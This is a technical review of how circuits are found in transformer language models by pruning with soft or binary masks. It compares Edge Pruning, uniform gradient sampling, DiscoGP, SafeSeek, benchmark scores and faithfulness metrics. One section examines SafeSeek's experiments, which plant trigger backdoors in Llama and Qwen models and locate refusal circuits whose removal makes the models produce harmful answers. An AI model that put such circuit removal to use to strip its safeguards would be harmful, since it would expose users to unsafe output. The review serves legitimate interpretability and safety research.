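The average slope between 0 and 1 equals the full effect of the switch, so the slope at a uniformly random α is correct on average, though any single slope may be far off.

In the three-edge example, averaging the slope gives a different result from using the slope at one end. Suppose one edge is kept, another is removed, and the third has the value α. The output is min(1.2, 1 + α), so its slope is 1 until α reaches 0.2 and 0 afterwards. Extrapolating from the slope at α = 0 gives an increase of 1 when the edge is opened, and extrapolating from α = 1 gives no change when it is closed. The average slope between α = 0 and α = 1 is 0.2, which is exactly the change in output from 1 to 1.2.

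In each draw, α takes one of three kinds of value:

- a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, with probability w = θ(1 − θ)
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

For an edge with θ = 0.5, a quarter of the draws are fractional, and the rest split evenly between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.9, 9% are fractional, 85.5% are 1 and 5.5% are 0. Only the fractional draws carry information about an edge's own effect on the loss. Whole-number draws on other edges provide realistic conditions for measuring that effect.

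The calculus is exact only when a single edge is fractional and all others are fully open or closed. To save compute, Li and Janson let many edges be fractional at once and assume that they barely affect each other's slopes. This assumption is strong early in training because every edge starts at a θ of about 0.73, which makes roughly a fifth of them, around 6,400, fractional in each draw. Among edges whose θ has reached 0.99, only about 1% are fractional.

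Interactions between edges are a concern. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another pathway that enters the same component. If both have fractional masks, the slope for one is computed with the other partly open, a state that no final circuit contains.

Half-open edges can also distort the value that replaces a removed activation. Li and Janson use corrupted activations as replacements, but they also use a constant trained to do as little damage as possible, a method they call optimal ablation. They update this constant only on draws where the edge is fully removed, because training on half-open edges would move it toward the value that works best in a blend with the original activation.

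Li and Janson found better circuits with uniform gradient sampling than with hard concrete masks, ACDC or edge attribution patching. This held on both tasks they tried, IOI and a comparison of years, and for all the replacement methods they tested. On IOI with corrupted activations, a circuit from uniform gradient sampling reached a KL divergence of 0.220 with 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality. Li and Janson also ran Edge Pruning itself, and it did no better than their own version of hard concrete masks, so a weak baseline is unlikely to explain the difference.

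The improvement probably comes more from a better search than from easier rounding. With uniform gradient sampling, all but a handful of edges ended with clearly high or low probabilities, and the choice of threshold made little difference. But including most of the undecided hard concrete edges didn't change the results much either. Li and Janson don't report scores before rounding for the two methods, so their comparison can't confirm this explanation.

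### Masks against gradient scores

Mask methods look less dominant in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025). The benchmark measures how strongly a circuit prefers the right answer to the wrong one. It expresses this as a ratio that is 1 when the circuit's preference matches the full model's and 0 when the circuit does no better than a model with everything replaced. Two scores then summarize circuits of many sizes:

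- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance of the ratio from 1, so lower is better.
- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of the ratio itself, so higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that work against the right answer may prefer that answer more strongly than the model does.

Mueller and colleagues did not test Edge Pruning. Uniform gradient sampling was their only mask method, and it needed too much memory for the two larger models. These are the CMD scores where it ran on language models:

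| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with gradients averaged over several inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The averaged gradients (EAP-IG-inputs in the benchmark) did best overall across both scores and all models. Masks matched them on IOI but did clearly worse on multiple choice. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to fit a mask for every edge. Exact patching, which uses neither a relaxation nor a gradient, did worse on Qwen than the three gradient and mask methods in the table. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to run it on fewer examples, and because testing edges separately may not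 predict the effect of removing many at once.

The results differ from those in 2024, when edge attribution patching had a KL divergence of 3.47 and Edge Pruning had 0.25, partly because the metric is different. KL divergence covers the model's whole output distribution, while the benchmark compares only two answers. The benchmark also averages over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges on a linear scale, so circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges make up only about 5% of the score. Bhaskar and colleagues ran their comparison at 3.4%. A method could be much better at finding very small circuits and gain almost nothing in its benchmark score.

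### Starting from gradient scores

For the benchmark's 2025 shared task, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) entered a version of Edge Pruning that started from gradient scores. They ranked the edges within each layer by the size of their EAP-IG-inputs score, converted the ranks into starting masks, and trained for 1,000 steps. Masks between 0 and 1 don't indicate whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer, so they restored the signs after training, using either the original scores or a new gradient.

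On the private test set, average CPR rose from 1.59 for the gradient scores alone to 1.75. Nearly all of this came from GPT-2 on IOI, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.37. The two Qwen results changed by 0.02 or less. Average CMD worsened slightly, from 0.03 to 0.04, although it would be level with the organizers' baseline figures in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The entry found circuits that favored the right answer more strongly but did not match the model's own behavior more closely.

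Mondorf and colleagues give no result for Edge Pruning from an ordinary start, so it is unclear how much the warm start contributed. Their best entry averaged the warm-started masks with three sets of gradient scores and reached a CPR of 1.83 and a CMD of 0.03.

Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD by changing how they chose edges after scoring them. According to Arad and colleagues, the team dropped edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the data, then assembled the circuit with integer programming, which searches directly over discrete choices. They scored 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 and 0.01 with Qwen, but did worse than EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, at 0.45 against 0.14. Evidently, the hardening step can greatly improve or worsen a method's results, even when the methods start from the same kind of gradient scores.

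Gradient scores can also reduce the number of edges before mask training begins. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) removes low-scoring edges first and runs Edge Pruning on the rest, which made the search 46% faster with no loss of faithfulness. The first removal is a hard choice that mask training can't reverse, so it has to be loose enough to keep edges that matter only in combination, such as those of the IOI heads that steer attention away from the repeated name.

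### Masks since 2024

Later work extends masks to other parts of the model and to other kinds of models. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns masks for nodes at several levels of detail. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP, a method that masks individual weights as well as edges, to speech models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that methods that optimize all edges together still tend to beat heuristic ones, and that DiscoGP has the best reported performance.

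*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses Li and Janson's approach for a new goal, translating a trained transformer back into a readable program, which is roughly the reverse of what Tracr does. Its first stage learns a probability of keeping each edge, along with the constants that replace removed edges. As in the original method, the constants are updated only on draws in which the edge is fully removed.

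Whether masks need random draws is an open question. Noise helped a great deal in *GSQ*, the compression study by Dadgarnia and colleagues. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), another compression study, it made hard concrete masks perform slightly worse. With 20% of LLaMA-7B removed, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, 12.62 for the full model) was 16.52 with random draws and 16.30 without them. The paper's complete method, also deterministic, reached 15.20. *GSQ* picks a value for each weight, while the other method removes whole structures, and neither study looked for circuits.

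*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) criticizes ad hoc sparsification for breaking paths and including components that fail under intervention. Its method selects edges by their marginal contribution, using a single threshold for the whole network and a statistical test that limits false inclusions. Edge Pruning instead sets the number of edges from the average mask and does not separately test whether each edge belongs.

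## Safety circuits found with and without binary masks in training

Edge Pruning trains soft masks and rounds them at the end. Two other mask methods, DiscoGP and SafeSeek, run the model with binary masks throughout training and use soft values only for the gradient. The SafeSeek paper also reports a version trained with soft masks, so the two approaches can be compared on questions about safety.

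### DiscoGP draws a new hard circuit at every step

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, which learns a mask for every edge of GPT-2 small and for most of its individual weights. The mask equations are the same in the published version, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025). Each mask has a trainable score l, and every training step draws

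s = sigmoid((l − log(log u₁ / log u₂))/τ)

where u₁ and u₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and τ is the temperature. The mask is 1 if s exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A straight-through estimator then passes the gradient to s.

With this noise, a mask with score l is 1 with probability exactly sigmoid(l) at any temperature. A score of 0 keeps the part in half of the draws, and a score of 3 keeps it in 95%. DiscoGP penalizes the average of sigmoid(l), which is the expected share of parts kept, so a part that is always on adds as much to the penalty as two that are each on half the time.

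Each draw turns every part fully on or off, so it is a real circuit, but the researcher still has to choose one final circuit, for example by keeping all parts with a positive score. Parts that are each on in only 1% of draws can matter together and still all be left out of the final circuit, as with the thousand masks of 0.01.

DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros. Yu and colleagues defend this choice by comparing the activations that edges carry on clean and corrupted prompts. On IOI, the two sets of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.597 when an unrelated sentence replaced the corrupted prompt. They conclude that an edge filled with a corrupted activation may still pass on much of the task's information. But the small remaining difference could encode the name that the task depends on.

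On IOI, a circuit with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights chose the right name every time. Without this circuit, the model was right 49.2% of the time, which is about chance. The published Edge Pruning baseline also reached 100%, with 2.97% of the edges. However, the baseline's accuracy, KL divergence and edge density match the 2024 figures for DiscoGP restricted to edges, so it would be risky to use these results to compare binary and soft masks.

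Training with binary masks also doesn't correct for a narrow objective. DiscoGP's KL divergence of 0.020 on IOI is measured over only the candidate answers. When *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* scored a DiscoGP circuit on the whole vocabulary, the divergence was 6.69, although the circuit still chose the right name 93.1% of the time.

### SafeSeek's two attribution questions

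In *SafeSeek*, a different group (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model responsible for a safety-relevant behavior. Their first case is a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. They knew the backdoor existed, but not which parts of the model carried it. The second case is the refusal of harmful requests, which the models had learned in their ordinary safety training.

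For each behavior, SafeSeek trains two sets of masks together. One set should leave a nearly complete model without the behavior, and the other should leave a small circuit that produces the behavior by itself. Each mask multiplies the output of an attention head or a neuron (here, a single output of a weight matrix), so removing a head or neuron sets its output to zero.

SafeSeek computes each mask's soft value as m = sigmoid(z), where z is trainable. The forward pass uses 1 if m is above a threshold such as 0.5, and 0 otherwise, with no random draws. Yu and colleagues argue that soft masks would need rounding or sampling after training, which creates what they call a "training-testing inconsistency". SafeSeek avoids this because it tests the same hard circuit that it ran at the end of training.

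### Two models with zero attack success

The main comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its backdoor makes the model give a fixed refusal to harmless requests containing the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a model produces the output an attacker wants. For the backdoor, this output is the planted refusal, so successful removal lowers the rate. For the refusal circuit, it is an answer that a separate safety classifier judges harmful, so the rate should rise if the removed parts supported refusals.

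| Model | Units removed | Attack success | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With backdoor | none | 100.0% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 56.6% |
| Backdoor removed, binary masks | 0.42% of neurons | 0.0% | 72.0% | 67.2% | 57.0% |
| Backdoor removed, soft masks | 0.10% of neurons | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Original, no backdoor | none | 0.8% | 72.5% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Refusal circuit removed, binary masks | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 67.6% | 64.2% | 52.9% |
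| Refusal circuit removed, soft masks | 0.20% of heads, 2.72% of neurons | 21.1% | 41.9% | 57.2% | 53.7% |

GSM8K consists of math word problems, MMLU of exam questions with four options, and HellaSwag of passages with four possible continuations. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU and HellaSwag, so the model from the soft backdoor run had lost essentially all its measured abilities. Its answers to triggered prompts had no overlap with the reference answers (a ROUGE score of 0.0, against 52.7 with binary masks). It had stopped producing the planted refusal because it could no longer give any sensible answer.

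Anyone who looked only at attack success would conclude the opposite, because the soft masks seem to locate the backdoor in a quarter as many neurons and remove it completely. On prompts from another dataset, they also look slightly better, with 0.0% attack success against 0.4%. A developer might then release the model as repaired, or report that the backdoor occupies 0.10% of its neurons.

For refusals, the binary run found a small set of parts whose loss raised attack success to 96.9%. In the soft run, attack success rose to only 21.1%, which wrongly suggests that refusals are spread widely through the model and would survive the loss of any small set of parts. The benchmark scores are also a weaker warning here, because GSM8K fell sharply but HellaSwag was slightly higher than in the binary run.

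### Was rounding to blame?

The comparison shows that SafeSeek worked much better with binary masks, but it doesn't measure a discretization gap, because Yu and colleagues give only one score per run. They don't say in the main text or appendices whether they rounded the soft masks before testing, or how.

Whether the masks were rounded before testing matters for the backdoor run. If they were, 99.9% of the neurons were working at full strength and losing the other 0.10% ruined the model, which could happen if those few neurons were vital. If they weren't, many of the remaining neurons may have been working at reduced strength, and the model broke without any rounding.

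The starting values could also explain the difference. According to the appendix, every z starts at 0.2, which gives a soft value of 0.55. With binary masks, this is above the threshold, so training starts with an intact model. With soft masks, the same value would scale every masked output to 55%, and a signal passing through two masked units in a row would keep about 30% of its strength. Soft training would then have to repair the model before it could locate a safety circuit.

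The main text instead says that z starts near infinity, where every mask is close to 1 and both versions would begin intact. But the sigmoid is so flat there that the masks would hardly move, so the appendix probably gives the value used in practice. Yu and colleagues don't mention a separate starting value for the soft runs. They say that without the straight-through estimator, SafeSeek "fails to converge on valid masks". In Gerlach's terms, this would be a training gap, because it describes training that fails to find a good solution rather than rounding that makes a good solution worse.

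In the refusal case, the soft run removed about one-fifteenth as many heads as the binary run but more than three times as many neurons. Its weak effect seems to come from removing the wrong parts rather than too few. A shortage of removed heads is probably not the cause, because another binary run reached 96.1% attack success by removing 0.32% of neurons and no whole heads, although the neurons it could remove included those inside the attention layers.

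The soft version is also a weak baseline because it uses a plain sigmoid without random draws, unlike the hard concrete masks in Edge Pruning. The comparison covers only one model and one type of backdoor, with no repeated runs.

SafeSeek also has failures unrelated to rounding. One of its backdoors makes Llama misclassify news articles written in a poetic style. Removing the circuit found with binary masks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 15.2%, but the rate was still 30.1% on articles from another dataset.

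### The removed neurons are not the isolated circuit

SafeSeek's two sets of masks locate the Llama backdoor differently. Removing 0.42% of the neurons stops the backdoor, while a circuit with about 1.7% of the neurons reproduces it in isolation. The overlap figures show that the removed neurons and the isolated circuit are mostly different, although Yu and colleagues treat them as the same thing.

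The isolated circuit contains about 1.7% of all neurons, and about 1.70% of all neurons belong to both the circuit and the cleaned model. Almost all of the circuit is therefore still present in the cleaned model, so few of its neurons can be among those whose removal stopped the backdoor. Yu and colleagues instead interpret the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor and the model's normal abilities use separate parts.

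The isolated circuit may not be the mechanism the full model uses. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* warns that pruning with zero or mean replacement may assemble a new solution from the available parts instead of uncovering the existing one. Binary masks don't prevent this, because the new solution would also be a binary circuit.

The evidence for the isolated refusal circuit has a similar weakness. The circuit keeps 0.32% of Llama's heads and 1.38% of its neurons, and its attack success is 0.0%. It probably does refuse, since the training objective rewards refusals, but a model that produces nonsense would also score 0.0%, as the soft backdoor run did.

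### The gradient belongs to a different function

Binary masks avoid the rounding step, but the hard threshold has no useful gradient. The straight-through estimator treats the threshold's output as if it changed in proportion to the soft value. It then uses the gradient at the mask's current setting, fully on or fully off, to estimate the effect of switching the mask to the other setting.

In the earlier example with output min(1.2, 1 + α), the slope at either end misstates the effect of the switch. Straight-through training therefore overrates the edge when it is missing and assigns it no value when it is present. Li and Janson address this problem by sampling α between the two ends.

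The full three-edge example can make training cycle. Suppose all three soft values start at 0.55 and the objective penalizes their sum. All the edges are on, so the output is capped at 1.2 and the error has zero gradient. The size penalty lowers the three values at the same rate until they cross 0.5 together, which removes every edge and drops the output to 0. The error then pushes all three values back up by equal amounts. The edges return together, so training never evaluates the correct two-edge solution.

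Units in a real model affect the output differently, so their masks wouldn't change identically. Still, SafeSeek starts all its masks at the same value and adds no noise to separate them. DiscoGP's random draws would sometimes turn on exactly two of the three edges. This may partly explain why noise lowered the final error in the compression experiments by Dadgarnia and colleagues, even with a hard forward pass.

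SafeSeek's sigmoid also makes early decisions hard to reverse. The gradient that reaches z contains the factor m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at the threshold but 0.018 when z is 4 or −4. If training has pushed a unit's z far to the wrong side, there is little gradient to move it back.

### Choosing the circuit's size again after training

OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers shows that binary masks can still leave a choice to make at the end. The models are small, trained on Python code, and have mostly zero weights. Gao and colleagues prune them with straight-through masks and describe the resulting gradient as biased. The masks start from slightly different random values, so they don't all cross the threshold together.

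The method needs a lot of tuning. For each combination of model and task, an automatic tuner ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings. The first results were generally poor, and the later ones were much better. This makes SafeSeek's comparison harder to interpret, because a single set of training settings can make either kind of mask look bad.

After training, Gao and colleagues search for the number of nodes that exactly reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. This number sometimes differs substantially from the number at the end of training, so the final circuit may never have run during training. A binary forward pass guarantees a zero discretization gap only if the researcher keeps the circuit from the last training step unchanged.

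Gao and colleagues then rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, because the hard circuits often gave badly calibrated probabilities. So some of a circuit's low loss can come from a correction that the original model doesn't contain. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

They also tried pruning with hard concrete masks and could not beat their step-function method. This favors binary masks over a stronger relaxation than SafeSeek's plain sigmoid. But they give no figures, and a model with mostly zero weights may respond to pruning differently from an ordinary one.

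### Soft masks that survive rounding

Multi-granular node pruning is evidence that soft masks can work even at the level of single neurons. Like Edge Pruning, it trains hard concrete masks and rounds them at the end, but it does so for whole blocks, attention heads and neurons at the same time. The four methods differ in more than their forward passes:

| Method | Masks in the forward pass | Replacement for removed parts | Choice left after training |
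|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | Binary, drawn at random | Zero | Which parts to keep for good |
| SafeSeek | Binary, fixed threshold | Zero | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Binary, fixed threshold | Mean activation | Number of nodes |
| Multi-granular node pruning | Soft, drawn at random | Corrupted activation | Rounding each mask |

The rounding rule for node pruning is lenient. It keeps a unit if

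log α > β·log(−γ/ζ)

With the constants β = 0.66, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, the right side is about −1.58. At this value, half of the random draws give a mask of exactly 0, and the noise-free mask of Louizos and colleagues would be about 0.10. A unit that was barely open during training can therefore end up fully open. A threshold of 0.5 on the noise-free mask would remove every unit with log α below 0. The lenient rule lowers the risk of deleting many weak but useful units but makes the circuit larger. A second rule removes everything inside a block if the block's own mask rounds to 0.

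On IOI with GPT-2, the resulting node circuit chose the right name 95.8% of the time. It left out half of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, while Edge Pruning kept them all. Its KL divergence was higher than Edge Pruning's, at 0.466 against 0.169. On the year-comparison task, the two methods had nearly the same KL divergence (0.048 and 0.044), and the node circuit was 99.2% accurate.

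*Multi-Granular Node Pruning* reports no scores for these masks before rounding, so the IOI result only shows that rounding added at most 0.466 to the divergence. Much of that 0.466 could come from removing so many neurons. The circuits were at least stable on Llama-3.2-1B, where five runs with different starting masks kept largely the same attention heads, whereas Edge Pruning's repeated runs on GPT-2 found different edges.

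## What a fully hard circuit still leaves undecided

When every mask is exactly 0 or 1, nothing is left to round. The researcher still has to score the circuit and choose between it and other candidates. Mistakes at this stage can look like rounding errors because, in both cases, a circuit with a good score turns out to be a poor account of the model.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

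Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores can be used to pick the better of two hard circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit could score better just by keeping more of the model. They based each circuit's faithfulness score on its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. Its behavioral score was the share of its answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, mistakes included. For the year-comparison task, they counted correct answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the worse behavioral score.

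The circuits came from ACDC, two versions of edge attribution patching, and Edge-SP, which trains a mask for each edge and then keeps the highest-scoring edges up to a fixed number. The results cover four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI. The points lost are the average behavioral difference within misranked pairs.

| Method | Misranked, activations from another prompt | Points lost | Misranked, zero replacement | Points lost |
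|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| The same with averaged gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The relaxation can't be the common cause of the misrankings, because ACDC makes only hard choices and its circuits were misranked too. With activations from another prompt, they were misranked more often than those of Edge-SP, the only method here that trains masks. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without search, by swapping parts of a published circuit for parts outside it. The score still misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the resulting circuit pairs, depending on the task.

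Most losses are small when the replacement activations come from another prompt. Each of the 100 test prompts ran with three replacement prompts, so a task with one answer per prompt yields 300 answers, and a loss of one point is three answers. The behavioral score also depends only on the top answer, so it can rank nearly equal circuits differently from KL divergence without either being wrong. Zero replacement produced much larger reversals. On the year-comparison task, it misranked 53.4% of the pairs made without a search, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 points worse.

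### Changing the inputs of what remains

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Suppose an attention head uses position information from a removed edge to find a name. If that edge now carries an activation from another prompt, the head may attend to the wrong token, even though it works well in the full model. A rival circuit that depends less on this edge could then score better.

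To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a behavioral difference of at least 0.5 points. They restored the full model's activations on some of the removed edges and left both circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of edges, restoring between 5% and 80% of the groups of removed inputs. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on both the search prompts and the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring 5% of the groups was enough, with a median of 17 restored edges.

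The ranking therefore often depends on a few inputs from outside the circuit. It is less clear that distortion made the original ranking wrong, because the behavioral score comes from circuits that also run with activations from another prompt, so it is subject to the same distortion. All 100 pairs were misranked at the start, so the result doesn't show how often the same changes would overturn a correct ranking. Restored activations can also give a circuit information that it couldn't compute itself, so Geng and colleagues treat restoration as a diagnostic and don't propose it as a new score.

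### The replacement helps define the task

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already shown how much the replacement matters. It rescored the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. That test used mean replacement on whole components, at token positions specified by the circuit.

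Replacing individual edges instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt gave lower scores than using average activations, and replacing activations at every token position also lowered the score. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave a higher result than computing one percentage from the averaged values.

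The three-edge example, with its target of 1.2, shows how the replacement can change the right answer. Now let each removed edge contribute a fixed replacement value:

| Value on each removed edge | Output with no edges kept | With one kept | With two kept | Smallest circuit with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | Two edges |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | One edge |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No edges |

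Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a small Tracr transformer that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. One edge carries only the token positions, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit needs this edge if ablation replaces its activation with zero, which destroys the position information, but not if ablation uses an activation from another prompt, which preserves it.

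An earlier comparison had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but its searches replaced activations with ones from other prompts. All three search methods, including one that trains masks, therefore appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for the search and the reference circuit, and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. The relaxation had therefore not caused the mask method's errors.

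Often no single replacement value is correct. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and averages if it only has to determine which name to output.

### Two circuits with 4.1% overlap

Even with a fixed replacement and score, the best circuit may not be unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses DiscoGP, which trains with binary masks, to find two very different IOI circuits in GPT-2. After the first run has produced a circuit R, the second run adds an overlap penalty to the training objective:

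overlap penalty = (1/|E|)·Σ sigmoid(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

As in DiscoGP's usual size penalty, sigmoid(lₑ) is the probability of keeping edge e, and |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. The size penalty already applies to every edge, so reusing an edge from the first circuit adds a further penalty.

The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both output the right name every time. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The circuits have more components in common than edges, so they differ mainly in how the components are connected.

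The circuits already varied between runs without the penalty, and the penalty made them vary more. Without it, 20 runs from different random starts averaged 99.95% accuracy but shared only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one run. With the penalty, they shared 11 of 7,382. ACDC also found different circuits when it visited the attention heads within each layer in a different order. Only 174 of 608 edges appeared in every ACDC circuit.

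### Many mechanisms or many sufficient subgraphs

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that the model has several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. They would therefore differ from backup heads, which take over only after the main heads are removed. On this view, each discovered circuit is real and causally relevant, but none is the model's only mechanism for the task.

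The paper supports this with a counting argument. There are so many ways to choose a given number of edges that some very different choices must have nearly the same effect on the output. The argument assumes that the edges' effects are approximately additive. It shows only that two circuits can match each other, so the proof must separately assume that they match the full model.

The removal results make it doubtful that the two IOI circuits are independent mechanisms. Without the first circuit's edges, the model's accuracy drops to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. If the second circuit worked independently in the full model, it should still give the right answer. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the second circuit works only when almost everything else is set to zero. DiscoGP's training also rewards circuits whose removal disables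 the task, so the drop is partly a result of the training objective.

A narrow objective allows a wider range of solutions. In Edge Pruning runs on IOI, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 34% when they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. It fell to 6.4% when training used only a task-specific loss.

The smallest circuit in the paper raises the same doubt. The edges common to repeated runs formed an 11-edge circuit with more than 90% accuracy. An exhaustive search within it found three edges that reach 86.7% alone. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to attention head 10.7, and then to the output. Cutting any one of them in the full model breaks the chain but leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model doesn't depend on this chain. Cutting any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, which suggests that the second cut lowers accuracy by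 disrupting other routes.

The chain may work through a shortcut. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the score of names it attends to. The three-edge circuit keeps the input that determines what the head passes on, but zeroes the inputs that determine where it attends. The head should then spread its attention evenly and suppress the repeated name more than the name that appears once. The circuit would often give the right answer this way, without directing attention as the full model does.

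With all three edges forbidden, DiscoGP found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the mixed IOI task. It did find good circuits without them when the two name orders were treated as separate tasks. Whether an edge counts as essential therefore depends on which prompts the researcher groups together.

### Different edges, similar behavior

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three possible reasons for such variety: a noisy search, several subgraphs that do the same job, and independent pathways in the model. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the sequences contained words of different frequencies.

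In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same frequency group. Yet across the five models, circuits did almost equally well on each other's test data, with average accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Edges that appeared for only one frequency group improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

The tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorized table. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. For the copying task, they conclude that the evidence supports a noisy search and several equivalent subgraphs. That evidence is consistent with independent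 pathways but doesn't establish them. The evidence for IOI similarly suggests that a search can build many sufficient circuits, but this doesn't prove that the model normally uses each one as a separate mechanism.

A circuit's size also depends partly on the chosen threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction with the next lower and next higher ACDC thresholds, and circuit size varied by a factor of about 2 to 3 across the three settings. In the largest model, the circuits had 3,770, 2,097 and 1,197 edges. Transfer to other frequency groups, measured as accuracy on those groups divided by accuracy on the mixed group used for extraction, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points from its value at the chosen threshold. This ratio would stay the same if both accuracies fell by the same proportion, so it doesn't show that the circuits remained equally accurate.

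### A hard score as the reference for a soft one

The discretization gap is still well defined if the soft and hard versions use the same prompts, metric and replacement, but its size can depend on the replacement. In the example with three masks of 0.4, rounding raises the error from 0 to 1.44 when removed edges are replaced with zeros. With a replacement value of 0.6, each edge contributes 0.4·1 + 0.6·0.6 = 0.76 before rounding, so the soft output reaches the ceiling of 1.2. After rounding, the three removed edges contribute 0.6 each and the output is still 1.2, so the gap is 0 even though the circuit has no edges.

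The rule for unselected edges has to match too. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains any of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges shared by all frequency groups this way, accuracy in the largest model was 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected edges. A hard score under this lenient rule could hide a large loss caused by rounding.

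Disagreement with a hard reference circuit is weak evidence of a rounding error, because repeated hard searches also disagree about which edges to include. A fairer test would score the soft masks and their rounded version, then compare the difference with the spread between repeated hard runs. It would also include the share of matching answers, since a small change in KL divergence can favor the worse version.

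## Attribution patching: predicting an intervention from a gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every replacement it tests, which is slow when there are thousands of components. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using a gradient to predict the results without making the replacements. Many circuit searches now start from these predictions, but their accuracy varies widely between components, tasks and models.

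### From a patch to a slope

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and ã its activation on the corrupted prompt. Let L be the metric, for example how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. Activation patching measures

true effect = L(ã) − L(a)

where L(ã) comes from a run on the clean prompt with only this activation replaced. To get a gradient, let the activation move gradually from a to ã as a number t goes from 0 to 1:

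L(a + t·(ã − a))

At t = 0 the model runs as usual, and at t = 1 the patch is complete. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates this curve by the straight line that touches it at t = 0. Following the line to t = 1 gives the attribution patching formula:

estimated effect = (ã − a) · ∂L/∂a, with the slope taken at the clean activation

An activation usually consists of many numbers. The dot means multiplying each number's change by its own slope and adding up the products.

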